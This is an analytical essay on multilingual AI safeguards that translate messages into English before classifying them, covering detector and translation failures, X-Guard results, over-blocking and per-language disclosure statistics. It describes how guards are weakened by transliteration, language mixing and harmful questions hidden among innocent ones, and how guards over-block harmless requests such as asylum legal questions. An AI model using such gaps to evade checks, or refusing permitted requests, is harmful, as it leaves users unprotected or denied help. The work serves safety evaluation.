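# The fairness of AI safeguards that are reliable only in well-translated languages

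## How protection through English works and where it weakens

Companies add safeguards to chatbots and other AI products to keep dangerous requests from being answered and dangerous answers from reaching the user. To build a safeguard, a developer needs a large set of messages labeled harmful or harmless, which doesn't exist in many languages. Some developers therefore build the safeguard only in English and rely on machine translation for other languages. In this approach, called pivot-based protection, the system translates text into English, the pivot language, and then judges or answers the translation. One safeguard can cover a hundred languages this way, but it protects people unequally because bad translations distort the messages it receives. Developers often know before release which languages will be most affected.

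For Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation*, linguists compared chatbots' answers to the same questions in English, Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish. One question came from a person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor for lack of immigration papers. In English, Google's Gemini sometimes declined to list herbal remedies, flagged the symptoms as serious and advised medical care. In Pashto, Arabic and Kurdish, it never declined. Gemini's refusal came from its own training, without a translation step. A translation step can also leave users unequally protected, and in that case one can trace the failure from one component to the next.

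### From message to decision

The simplest form of pivot-based protection is translate-then-classify. A detector identifies the language of the message, a translation system translates it into English, an English classifier labels the result as harmful or harmless, and the product acts on the label. The system's miss rate is the share of harmful messages it lets through, and its over-blocking rate is the share of harmless messages it stops.

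Protection can weaken when the language detector makes a mistake. English messages usually skip translation, so a message in another language that is misidentified as English goes to the English classifier untranslated. Hindi typed in Latin letters is a plausible example. According to *What Language is This?* (2026), detectors trained on carefully edited text often do poorly on social media posts and transliterated text, and they confuse close relatives such as Hindi and Urdu, or Syrian and Lebanese Arabic, more often than unrelated languages. Some of these confusions do little harm, since one translator may handle both dialects. Very short messages are also hard to identify, because the same few words can be valid in more than one language (*OpenLID-v3*, 2026). Developers can't simply rely on published scores, because *CommonLID* (2026), a test on human-labeled web text in 109 languages,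 indicates that earlier tests overestimate accuracy for many languages.

Many people also mix languages within a sentence. *ILID* (2025) describes this as common in informal writing in India and as a reason detectors fail to identify a message's main language. For speech, *Anuvani-LID* (2026) treats it as a badly posed task to give a single language label to an utterance in Hinglish, the everyday blend of Hindi and English.

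Translation causes the largest set of failures, the most obvious being lost meaning. Suppose a question about how to poison a neighbour's dog is translated as a question about how to feed it. This is worse than gibberish because the result is fluent and harmless, so nothing about it would alert a classifier or a human reviewer. Slang and insults are especially likely to lose their meaning. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, observe that slurs and taboo words often have no direct equivalent in another language, and that people who post abuse online also switch languages, vary their spelling and disguise words on purpose.

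A translator may also decline to translate, because many translation systems are now general language models trained to refuse harmful requests. When Bell and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, as the translator, it refused some of the toxic messages. In such cases the classifier receives a harmless English apology instead of the message, which may then pass unless the developer treats a refusal as a warning sign. Further training on translation examples lowered the refusal rate in every language they tested. Detection improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of data, but got worse in some low-resource languages (those with little digital text or labelled data, however many people speak them). A translator can also soften a message without refusing it. To prevent such changes, *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided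 Translation* (2026), which presents a safety test, forbids the translating model to refuse, moralize, sanitize or add warnings.

Translation errors can also make a harmless message look harmful in English, so that the classifier blocks it. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) warns that a translator can pick a wrong and offensive word, invent one that matches nothing in the original, or reverse a sentence's meaning. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) counts a rate of added toxicity above 0.5% as high. Even at 0.5%, a product that handles millions of harmless messages a day would turn away many people.

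The English classifier makes errors even on perfect English. Translated English also differs somewhat from the English people write, and none of the classifiers Bell and colleagues tested was trained on translated text. They add that ideas of what counts as toxic vary between cultures, so a classifier may label even a faithful translation in a way that speakers of the original language would dispute.

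In the last step, the product may block the message, show a warning or a help line, call in a human reviewer, or do nothing. The developer has to decide which of these to do when the detector is unsure or the translation has plainly failed. No choice is neutral, because letting such messages through raises the miss rate for the languages concerned, and blocking them raises the over-blocking rate for the same languages.

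### Why the guarantee is conditional

A safety guarantee here is a developer's claim, rarely a proof, that a safeguard catches a stated share of harmful cases under stated conditions. For translate-then-classify, the decisive condition is a correct translation. To illustrate how much this matters, suppose the classifier catches 95% of harmful messages after a correct translation and 10% after a garbled one. Suppose also that 1,000 harmful messages arrive in each of two languages, and that the translator gets 98% of them right in one language and 60% in the other.

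| Invented example, 1,000 harmful messages | Language with 98% correct translation | Language with 60% correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translations | 980 | 600 |
| Caught among these (95%) | 931 | 570 |
| Garbled translations | 20 | 400 |
| Caught among these (10%) | 2 | 40 |
| Total caught | 933 (about 93%) | 610 (61%) |
| Missed | 67 (about 7%) | 390 (39%) |

If *t* is the share of harmful messages that the translator gets right, the share caught is 0.95*t* + 0.10(1 − *t*), or 0.10 + 0.85*t*. Each percentage-point drop in a language's translation accuracy therefore lowers the share caught by 0.85 points. The coverage gap is the difference in miss rate between the best-served and worst-served languages, here about 32 points.

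Bad translation causes most of the misses in the badly translated language. Of the 390 misses, 360 are garbled messages, and only 30 are messages that reached the classifier in good English and still passed. A better English classifier would therefore do little for these speakers. If its catch rate on correct translations rose from 95% to 99%, it would catch 39 more messages per thousand in the well-translated language and 24 more in the other, making both groups safer but widening the gap between them.

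Here *t* covers only harmful messages. A translator that does well on news articles may do much worse on slang, threats and drug names, and may refuse to translate some of them, so its general quality score probably makes the safeguard look better than it is. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gives an idea of realistic values. In its test, recent OpenAI models translated 296 harmful English requests into other languages, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each translation fully kept the meaning and the harmful intent. It accepted 96.6% of the translations into Haitian Creole, 91.2% into Swahili, 88.5% into Lao and 74.0% into Igbo. With the invented catch rates from above, these values would give about 92% protection for Haitian Creole and 73% for Igbo. The comparison is loose because the requests were translated out of English rather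 than into it, a model rather than a speaker judged the translations, and a partly preserved request counted as a failure although a classifier might still catch it.

### X-Guard, a working example

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) built a safeguard of this kind for 132 languages and published detailed results in *X-Guard*. The first of its three modules detects the language and sends English text straight to the third module and all other text to the second, a translator. It also looks for messages that hide a harmful question in one language between innocent questions in others, and has these translated piece by piece. The translator is an existing model for about 50 languages that the researchers trained further to cover the rest. The third module, a small language model, writes an assessment of the English text and then labels it safe or unsafe.

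X-Guard labelled 97.20% of the test items correctly in English and 70.38% across the 132 languages. It missed 4% of unsafe items in English and 35% across the other languages, and it wrongly blocked 1% of safe items in English and 23% across the other languages. Speakers of the other languages therefore got both less protection and more wrongful blocking, and no change of threshold can fix both.

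Accuracy was much lower than the average in some languages. It was 53.8% in Meitei (also called Manipuri), 54.4% in Bambara, 56.0% in Chichewa, 56.1% in Twi and 56.5% in Tajik. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 54.6%, slightly better than the safeguard did in Meitei and Bambara, because 273 of the 500 original test items were unsafe.

Upadhayay and Behzadan traced the low scores in several languages to specific translation failures, and their other results fit this explanation. After the extra training, the translator averaged 39.72 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, in the languages it had covered before and 19.07 in the newly added ones. In French, X-Guard scored only 70.4%, while Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety model that reads French directly, scored 87.2%. The French texts were evidently intelligible, so the translation into English lost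 some of the information in them.

French also shows why "well-translated" and "high-resource" are different properties. A language is well-translated if the system's own translator renders it into English accurately enough for the safeguard to work as tested. French has vast amounts of digital text, yet it scored 78.1% in X-Guard, below Sinhala. A developer who sorted languages by the amount of available data would have put the warning label on Sinhala instead of French.

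A bad translation does not always defeat the safeguard. One test message in Maithili, a language of India and Nepal, announced a plan to burn down local government offices and asked how to do it. The translation was inaccurate, but it kept the idea of damage to a building, and the last module labelled it unsafe. The 10% in the invented example represents cases like this.

The test has a serious limitation. Upadhayay and Behzadan took 500 answers that a language model had generated in English and machine-translated them into the other languages, so each item had already been through one machine translation before the safeguard translated it back. Some of the errors may come from that first translation, in which case the safeguard would do better on real messages. But translated test items contain little of the slang, mixed language and local references found in real messages, and the safeguard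 would do worse on these, since the two researchers name slang and culturally specific harm as weak points of their system. The data don't show which effect is larger. In addition, a panel of language models, not human speakers, decided which items were unsafe. The researchers describe X-Guard as a proof of concept, not a product in use.

### Guard models and trained refusals

X-Guard is a guard model, a separate model that labels a user's message or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. Developers normally also train the chatbot itself on examples of requests to decline, so it may refuse a message that the guard has let through. The Gemini case above concerned a refusal of this kind.

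The distinction matters because the two protections fail in different patterns. A guard that works through English depends on its translator, while trained refusals are much less closely tied to translation quality. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial chatbots on harmful prompts in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations failed most often in English. Harmful prompts succeeded against xAI's Grok 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The quality of the translated test prompts explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a given prompt was to refuse in another language, though severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme cases. The languages in which a chatbot refuses reliably are therefore a poor guide to where a translating guard will work.

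Because the chatbot's training is a second layer of protection, a message that the guard misses does harm only if the chatbot answers it. The harm still expected after all safeguards have been applied is called the residual risk. A high miss rate in the guard therefore doesn't measure harm directly, but it does mean that speakers of that language often have only the chatbot's training to protect them.

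Some multilingual safeguards rely on translation during training instead of translating each user's message into English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard trained on examples translated into other languages, so that it can read users' own words in 46 languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard for 100 languages that was trained on translated examples in 13. Neither guard needs a translator when it is used, but the translator's blind spots can remain in the training data. For instance, the Hindi examples for *HaloGuard 1.0* exclude Hindi written in Latin letters. Native data, by contrast, consist of examples and labels that speakers produce in their own language.

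A guard that reads the original language does not guarantee equal treatment either. In Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, three guards scored chatbot answers to asylum seekers' questions in English and Farsi. When only the language of its instructions changed between English and Farsi, one guard, Glider, gave the same answer scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases. Another guard rejected an answer to a Farsi speaker who had asked whether people may contest a demand by the Croatian authorities to unlock a phone, because it classed the answer as help with evading the law.

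### The responses in dispute

A developer that knows of a gap can respond in four ways, and people disagree about which is right. It can deploy the system unchanged in every language, on the ground that partial protection is better than none. It can deploy the system and publish how reliable the safeguard is in each language, so that users, buyers and regulators can judge it. It can restrict risky features or withhold the service where the safeguard is weak, but this risks levelling down, which means making people more equal by removing a benefit while helping nobody. Or it can build native safeguards with data and labels from speakers of each language, and accept the cost and delay.

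## The case for deploying in every language despite the gap

Supporters of deploying the system unchanged compare it with what speakers would have otherwise. Suppose a developer already offers a chatbot in a language and is deciding only whether to add a translating guard. In the invented example above, the guard catches 61% of harmful messages in the badly translated language and 93% in the other. Without the guard, speakers of the badly translated language would have only the chatbot's own training to protect them, and removing it for speakers of the other language too would not help them.

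This comparison settles whether to add the guard, but not whether to release the chatbot. Withholding the chatbot protects people from its harmful answers, unless they turn to a worse chatbot instead. To defend the release, supporters also have to show that people gain more from the chatbot than they lose through the harmful answers the guard misses. If supporters prefer the pivot to a safeguard built in the language itself, they also need a reason not to wait for that safeguard, and the lack of labelled data in many languages is one.

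The people who defend these premises rarely combine them. Bell and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, support the last one in *Translate, then Detect*. When a developer has no data for training a classifier in a language, they consider translating the text and then classifying it likely to be "a strong first choice of model", particularly if the translations are good. *CREST* makes a similar case for a guard trained on translations. The guard is trained on one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster of similar languages, and it then covers the rest of the cluster without labelled data.

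Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, make the argument from access in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*. They point out that people in the Global North use AI at roughly twice the rate of people in the Global South, and that the divide is still widening. However, they call for urgency about access, and a company could respond either by paying for better safeguards or by releasing products with weak ones.

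### Translation against direct classification

Whether the pivot is a good first choice depends on what else a developer could use. Bell and colleagues gathered ten datasets of human-written posts and comments that human annotators had labelled as toxic or not. They then ran 27 pipelines, each a classifier with or without a translator in front of it, on 17 languages. The pipelines used five translation systems and nine classifiers.

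For each language, the best translating pipeline was compared with classifiers that read the original text. Some of these were off-the-shelf classifiers trained on other data, such as a French classifier trained on social media posts and applied here to comments under videos. Others were trained on data from the same collection as the test messages, an advantage available in few languages.

The measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A classifier gives every message a toxicity score, and the developer sets a cut-off above which a message counts as toxic. A lower cut-off catches more toxic messages but also flags more harmless ones. The curve plots the share of toxic messages caught against the share of harmless messages flagged at every cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic message scores higher than a randomly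 chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

The table lists the AUC of the best pipeline of each kind, with languages ordered by how much web text exists in them.

| Language | Web documents (millions) | Original text, trained on other data | Original text, trained on matching data | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
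| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.42 | – | 0.45 |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.43 | – | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.38 | – | 0.45 |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | 0.44 | – | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Thai | 35.9 | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Arabic | 57.8 | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
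| Italian | 219.1 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Translation outperformed off-the-shelf classifiers in 13 of the 16 languages that had one, sometimes by a wide margin, as in Ukrainian and Turkish. It also outperformed classifiers trained on matching data in three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish), matched them to two decimal places in French and Italian, and scored more than 0.01 lower only in Russian. In most of these seven languages, a developer would lose little performance by translating instead of collecting data.

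The count of 13 overstates how well the method works, though. In Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, both approaches scored below 0.5, so they ranked toxic messages below harmless ones more often than above them. Four of these languages are among the 13 wins, including Kannada, where the score rose from 0.42 to 0.45, still too low to protect anyone. The five Indian languages share one dataset, and their low scores may come from a mismatch between its labels and what the classifiers had learned to look for.

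None of the nine remaining wins is in a low-resource language. Thai has the least web text among them, with 36 million documents. Among the languages with the least text, only Amharic had a good result, with translation reaching 0.99. That figure comes from 1,501 messages translated by a small general-purpose model. A nearly perfect score in the language with the least text is inconsistent with the rest of the results, so somebody should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

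Choosing the best pipeline for each language after seeing the results is also a problem. It requires labelled messages in that language, and the pivot's main attraction is that it works without them. When Bell and colleagues fixed the classifier in advance and chose only the translator afterwards, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. But no test of this kind can include a language without labelled data, so the claim that the pivot works in such languages is an extrapolation.

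The test also measured something narrower than chatbot safety, since a classifier that detects insults in social media posts may miss a polite request for help with a poison. The datasets differ by language, both in their source (tweets or discussions among Wikipedia editors) and in the content they label (hate speech or any toxic comment). Bell and colleagues therefore present their results as general trends, not as claims about how well translation works in a particular language.

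Developers can also skip both the translator and the specialized classifier and ask a language model to judge the original message. In the test, this was less accurate than translate-then-classify in six of seven low-resource languages. But the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model might do much better.

Tests with somewhat newer models give qualified support to pivoting through English. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, had five models classify about 4,500 posts in Urdu, a language with 246 million speakers, and then classify their own English translations of the same posts. Depending on the model, 2.4% to 9.9% of the posts were labelled normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English, so a developer who checked only the Urdu would have let them through.

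That measure counts changes in only one direction. In total, between 15.9% and 31.6% of posts got a different label after translation, including posts that a model flagged in Urdu but passed in English and posts that switched between "hateful" and "offensive". A flag on the English version also doesn't prove that the post was harmful. The share of labels that changed depended on the translator too. On a sample of 125 posts, three leading models changed 12.0% to 15.2% of their labels with Google Translate and 19.2% to 24.8% with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta.

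Kara-Isitt and colleagues cite earlier work with mixed results on translating text into English. In three low-resource South Asian languages, models did better on English translations than on the original text, but translation did not help with messages that mix languages. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026), which tests models that detect hateful memes, reports that translation removes context the models rely on and calls translation-based pipelines "unreliable and counterproductive" for moderation worldwide. Memes pack jokes and allusions into very few words, so they are probably harder to translate than an ordinary question to a chatbot.

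### When the average rises and the gap widens

Bell and colleagues raise an objection to translation, the method they recommend. To see what drives its benefit, they compared the same English classifier and multilingual classifier across languages. With all four translators they tried, translating helped more in languages with more web text. The gain also rose with translation quality in the two translators they checked for this. They conclude that translation may increase the disparity between better- and worse-resourced languages even if it's effective in general.

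The scores in the table show the same tendency. Among the 16 languages with an off-the-shelf classifier, translation raises the average AUC from 0.47 to 0.53 for the eight with less web text and from 0.79 to 0.88 for the eight with more. Both groups gain, but the gap between them grows from 0.32 to 0.35.

Improvements other than translation can also widen the gap between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, found that more capable moderation systems did better in nine of eleven languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and romanized Hindi. A developer who rejected the translation pivot because it widens the gap might have to reject most other improvements for the same reason.

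Supporters of deployment can reply that the absolute gain matters more than the relative gap. Improving the Turkish safeguard from 0.75 to 0.96 does not harm Thai speakers, whose own safeguard improves from 0.57 to 0.67. Scrapping the translator for the sake of equality would be levelling down, since it would return both groups to their earlier, lower figures. This reply is hard to reject if every group gains something, but it leaves open how much weight to give gains for people who were already better protected, a question that arises again with the remaining risk.

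Not every language group gains from translation, however. Translation lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.89 in Arabic and from 0.46 to 0.44 in Hindi, and left it unchanged in Hebrew. The Arabic result matters most, because a developer who sent all languages through English would have replaced a good direct classifier with a worse one. Developers could translate only where it helps, but they would have to give up the uniform system and would need labelled messages in each language to learn whether translation helps.

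The reply also leaves out a drawback of partial protection for the user. A guard that separates harmful from harmless messages poorly will block many harmless ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A guard with X-Guard's error rates outside English would catch 65 of them and block about 2,280 of the 9,900 harmless messages, or 35 harmless messages for every harmful one. With X-Guard's English error rates, it would catch 96 harmful messages and block 99 harmless ones, about one for one.

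Partial protection is better than none only if the guard catches enough harm to justify blocking some harmless messages. A guard with an AUC of 0.5 never does, because it flags the same share of harmful and harmless messages at any cut-off. When the guard blocks almost a quarter of speakers' ordinary questions, it also takes away part of the access that was supposed to justify the release.

### What access is worth

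The rest of the case depends on how much people gain from using the product. Usage figures at least suggest that language keeps many people from using AI. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) compared 147 countries and territories using Microsoft's usage data. Where a low-resource language dominates, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in 2025, against 21.3% elsewhere. Much of this difference reflects income, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for these, the researchers attributed a shortfall of 2.1 percentage points to language, which is about 20% of the usage in those countries (95% confidence interval 4% to 38%).

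The estimate is shaky because two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just include zero. The analysis also sorted countries by a single dominant language, which places the Democratic Republic of Congo among the high-resource countries, presumably because of French. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) credits faster adoption in Asia partly to better performance in Asian languages, with adoption rising most in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. People do seem to use a product more when it works in their language, but while low usage is evidence of a barrier, it is little evidence of how much they would gain from removing it.

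*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studied 686,722 conversations that 54,841 regular users had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. Schooling was the main purpose for most users in two thirds of countries. The share of users who came mainly for schoolwork tended to be larger in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per head), while leisure use rose with income. This counts in favour of access, since help with learning can have lasting value where teachers and books are scarce. But Daepp and Slaughter acknowledge that students may have been the first to adopt the technology in poorer countries. Some of the schoolwork may also have been cheating.

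Few of these conversations took place in low-resource languages. In Africa and Asia, the share of users who wrote mainly in English exceeded the estimated share of the population who know it, and African languages were almost absent. The evidence is therefore weaker for the languages that matter most to the argument. People who fall back on English get the English safeguard. A release in Igbo or Lao would mainly help people who can't use English, and they would get the weaker safeguard. Daepp and Slaughter warn that as gaps in access and skill close, a new divide may open in who experiences harm.

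Practitioners describe the benefits more directly. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about using language models in law, education and journalism. Interviewees in the Global South were generally more positive than those in Europe, North America and Oceania, and they used the models for more ambitious work. Where institutions lack resources, the models have begun to substitute for lawyers, teachers and journalists. For example, a chatbot gives people free legal information in Singapore's small claims tribunals, where no lawyers take part. The interviews compared regions and professions, so they are only indirect evidence about low-resource languages.

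Evidence on farm advice is more relevant to the people in question. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a small trial in which farmers had a dashboard of readings from sensors in their fields for 15 days, then a WhatsApp chatbot that explained such readings for another 15. They had largely stopped using the dashboard by the second week, but they used the chatbot almost daily. The chatbot may have benefited from novelty in so short a trial, and daily use does not show that harvests improved. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), an account by people who build such services, calls very low-resource languages crucial for reaching marginalized groups but concedes that language models still perform poorly in them.

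That concession points to a problem with the argument from access. People without a doctor, lawyer or agricultural adviser have the most to gain from a chatbot, but they are also the least able to check its answers. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* notes that models are often inaccurate where information is hardest to get. Popken and Raman likewise find that the ambitious uses they heard about make harm more likely and more severe. The value of access and the residual risk therefore tend to rise together. The case for immediate release is much stronger for help with homework and irrigation than for advising the undocumented patient with chest pain.

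Some developers handle risky questions separately instead of delaying the whole service. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a service in India for women with little access to care. It answers high-risk questions with templates prepared by experts and uses a language model to answer the rest from medical guidelines. This keeps most of the benefit without relying on the model for the most dangerous answers. But the system still has to recognize high-risk questions as users phrase them, so this safeguard can also fail in languages the system handles poorly.

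*Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the United Nations Development Programme and the Korea AI Safety Institute, makes a strong case for access, noting that more than 1.2 billion speakers of less-resourced languages still lack it. It also states that safeguards work less well in these languages, and that nobody can yet test systems systematically for safety in most low-resource languages. It recommends that developers proceed in phases, from reading the script and understanding the language to following instructions and finally to full safety monitoring, with measurable thresholds for language support. It also calls for safety tests in the language itself, so that developers no longer have to infer safety from translations. A developer who followed this advice would add each language as it became testable, and could not release the same system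 everywhere at once.

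## The case for publishing reliability language by language

A developer can also release the system everywhere and publish how well the safeguard works in each language. Supporters argue that a gap may be acceptable if the developer discloses it, because other people can then act on it. In the invented example above, the guard misses 7% of harmful messages in one language and 39% in the other. A clinic that knew the 39% figure could have a nurse check the chatbot's answers in that language. A bilingual user could ask medical questions in the language with the lower miss rate, and a regulator could demand a plan for improvement. If the developer published only the average, 23%, none of them would know which speakers were at greater risk.

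Sabadin and colleagues support part of this view. They want developers to publish error rates for every language and dialect, platforms to ask vendors for these rates instead of averages, and regulators to require them for the populations a service actually serves. But they don't argue that publishing a gap makes it acceptable. That depends on whether the figures are good enough to act on and whether the people who see them are able to act.

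### What a useful disclosure contains

Developers of guard models often describe coverage by counting languages: 46 for HaloGuard 1.0, 100 for CREST and 119 for Qwen3Guard. PolyGuard has only 17, and its developers trained it on all of them, but it could barely tell hateful from harmless messages in romanized Hindi when Sabadin and colleagues tested it. Developers can count a language because the training data contained some of it, whether or not the safeguard works in that language.

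A buyer needs both the miss rate and the over-blocking rate for each language, because changing a safeguard's cut-off lowers one and raises the other. The buyer also needs the number of test cases, because rates from small samples are less certain. If a safeguard misses none of 20 harmful messages, its true miss rate could still be as high as 16%, the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range for a proportion that works even in small samples). For 10 misses in 100 cases, the interval runs from about 6% to 17%, and for 80 misses in 800 cases, from about 8% to 12%.

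It also matters who wrote and labelled the test. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of multilingual safety data, assesses each language in a dataset separately, because a dataset described as carefully adapted by native speakers may still include languages that were added later by machine translation and checked by one person. Test sets can have the same flaw. X-Guard's accuracy figures, for example, rest on machine-translated items labelled by language models.

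Language models that act as judges may themselves be less reliable in some languages. Several of the studies covered in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) checked the judge's consistency only across all languages together. One study that compared judges with reference labels found that they had more trouble with Hindi than with English. This could become a problem on large platforms. Meta now uses AI to help measure how much rule-breaking content its platforms contain, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A judge that overlooks harm in Amharic would make the safeguard look better in that language than it is.

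For chatbots, the developer should also state how many times it ran each test. Zhang and colleagues found that responses to the same harmful prompt were less predictable in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in the other languages they tested. A single run could therefore make protection in these languages look better or worse than it usually is. For a pivot-based safeguard, the developer should also name the translator's version, since a new translator can change the results in every language except English.

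### How large a gap arises by chance

In an October 2026 protocol, Sabadin and colleagues propose that evaluators report the gap between the best- and worst-served languages as a main result. Native speakers write or check the test cases, and the developer keeps the cases out of the training data and renews them regularly. Each harmful case is paired with a harmless one that looks as similar as possible. For instance, a stranger who asks a 13-year-old to keep their chats secret from her mother may use the same words as an older sister planning a surprise present. The test also includes harmful messages without offensive words and messages that mix languages or scripts.

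Measured error rates can differ between languages even if the safeguard is equally reliable in all of them. Suppose the true error rate is *p* in every language and the developer tests *n* cases in each. The measured rates then vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an error rate of 10% and 100 cases, that is 3 percentage points. Across ten languages, the highest and lowest measured rates are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart, or 9.2 points. With 400 cases per language, this average gap halves to 4.6 points.

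Simulations by Sabadin and colleagues give the average gap, in percentage points, when every language has a true error rate of 10%.

| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

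A developer that adds languages without adding cases will therefore report a larger gap even if protection hasn't changed for anyone. The calculation can also show that a gap is real. X-Guard's developers tested 500 items in each of 132 languages. At an accuracy near 70%, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 11 points, far less than the 43 points between English and Meitei.

To test whether the gap between the highest and lowest rates is larger than chance would produce, Sabadin and colleagues pool the results, randomly reassign them to the languages thousands of times, and measure the gap each time. Each language keeps its original number of cases. The average of these gaps is the gap to expect by chance if all languages were served equally well, and the p-value is the share of rounds with a gap at least as large as the observed one. The more common bootstrap, which resamples the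 test cases to put an interval around the gap, does not work here. In their simulations with ten languages, its 95% interval never included a true gap of zero, because the gap cannot be negative, and it included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

They also calculate that, if the usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect one whose rate is 5 points higher. Harmful and harmless cases each need these numbers, as does each type of harm the developer reports on. Detecting even the 10-point difference in all of X-Guard's languages would take about 53,000 cases, each written or checked by a native speaker. Reliable figures are therefore much more expensive to produce than unreliable ones, and small developers may manage them for only some languages,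 but they can still list the others as untested.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tried the protocol on a keyword list, a toxicity classifier, PolyGuard, and two sizes of Qwen3Guard. They took their cases from two public test sets for hate speech detection, which native speakers had written or checked. The harmful cases, about 140 per language, express hatred without slurs or insults. The harmless cases, such as a post that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it, resemble hate speech.

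The table shows the results for the two larger guard models, including the AUC, the ranking measure used to compare translation with direct classification. The last column shows the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases, which is the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and on harmless ones. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: over-blocked | Missed | AUC | PolyGuard: over-blocked | Missed | AUC | Native speakers |
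|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 23.0% | 24.3% | 0.80 | 61.2% | 5.7% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 | 63.5% | 4.3% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Italian | 26.1% | 11.4% | 0.83 | 59.1% | 1.4% | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Dutch | 25.1% | 10.0% | 0.84 | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 | 65.4% | 5.5% | 0.77 | 0.91 |
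| Portuguese | 25.6% | 12.3% | 0.82 | 63.6% | 3.6% | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 0.80 | 63.0% | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 0.77 | 63.9% | 2.9% | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 69.0% | 15.9% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi (romanized) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions are in French, where the standard was low because the native speakers called 55% of the harmless cases hateful. The keyword list and the toxicity classifier did little better than chance in any language. The guard models did better in most languages but poorly in Arabic and romanized Hindi. The native speakers had no such trouble in these two languages, so the messages were not inherently ambiguous.

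Romanized Hindi shows why a developer should publish both error rates. Both models in the table blocked fewer harmless messages in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed far more hate in it. A report on over-blocking alone would make Hindi speakers look like the best-treated group. The keyword list flagged no Hindi messages at all, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries were in the Devanagari script and the test messages were in Latin letters. In Arabic, by contrast, PolyGuard over-blocked more than in any other language and also missed more hate than in any language except Hindi.

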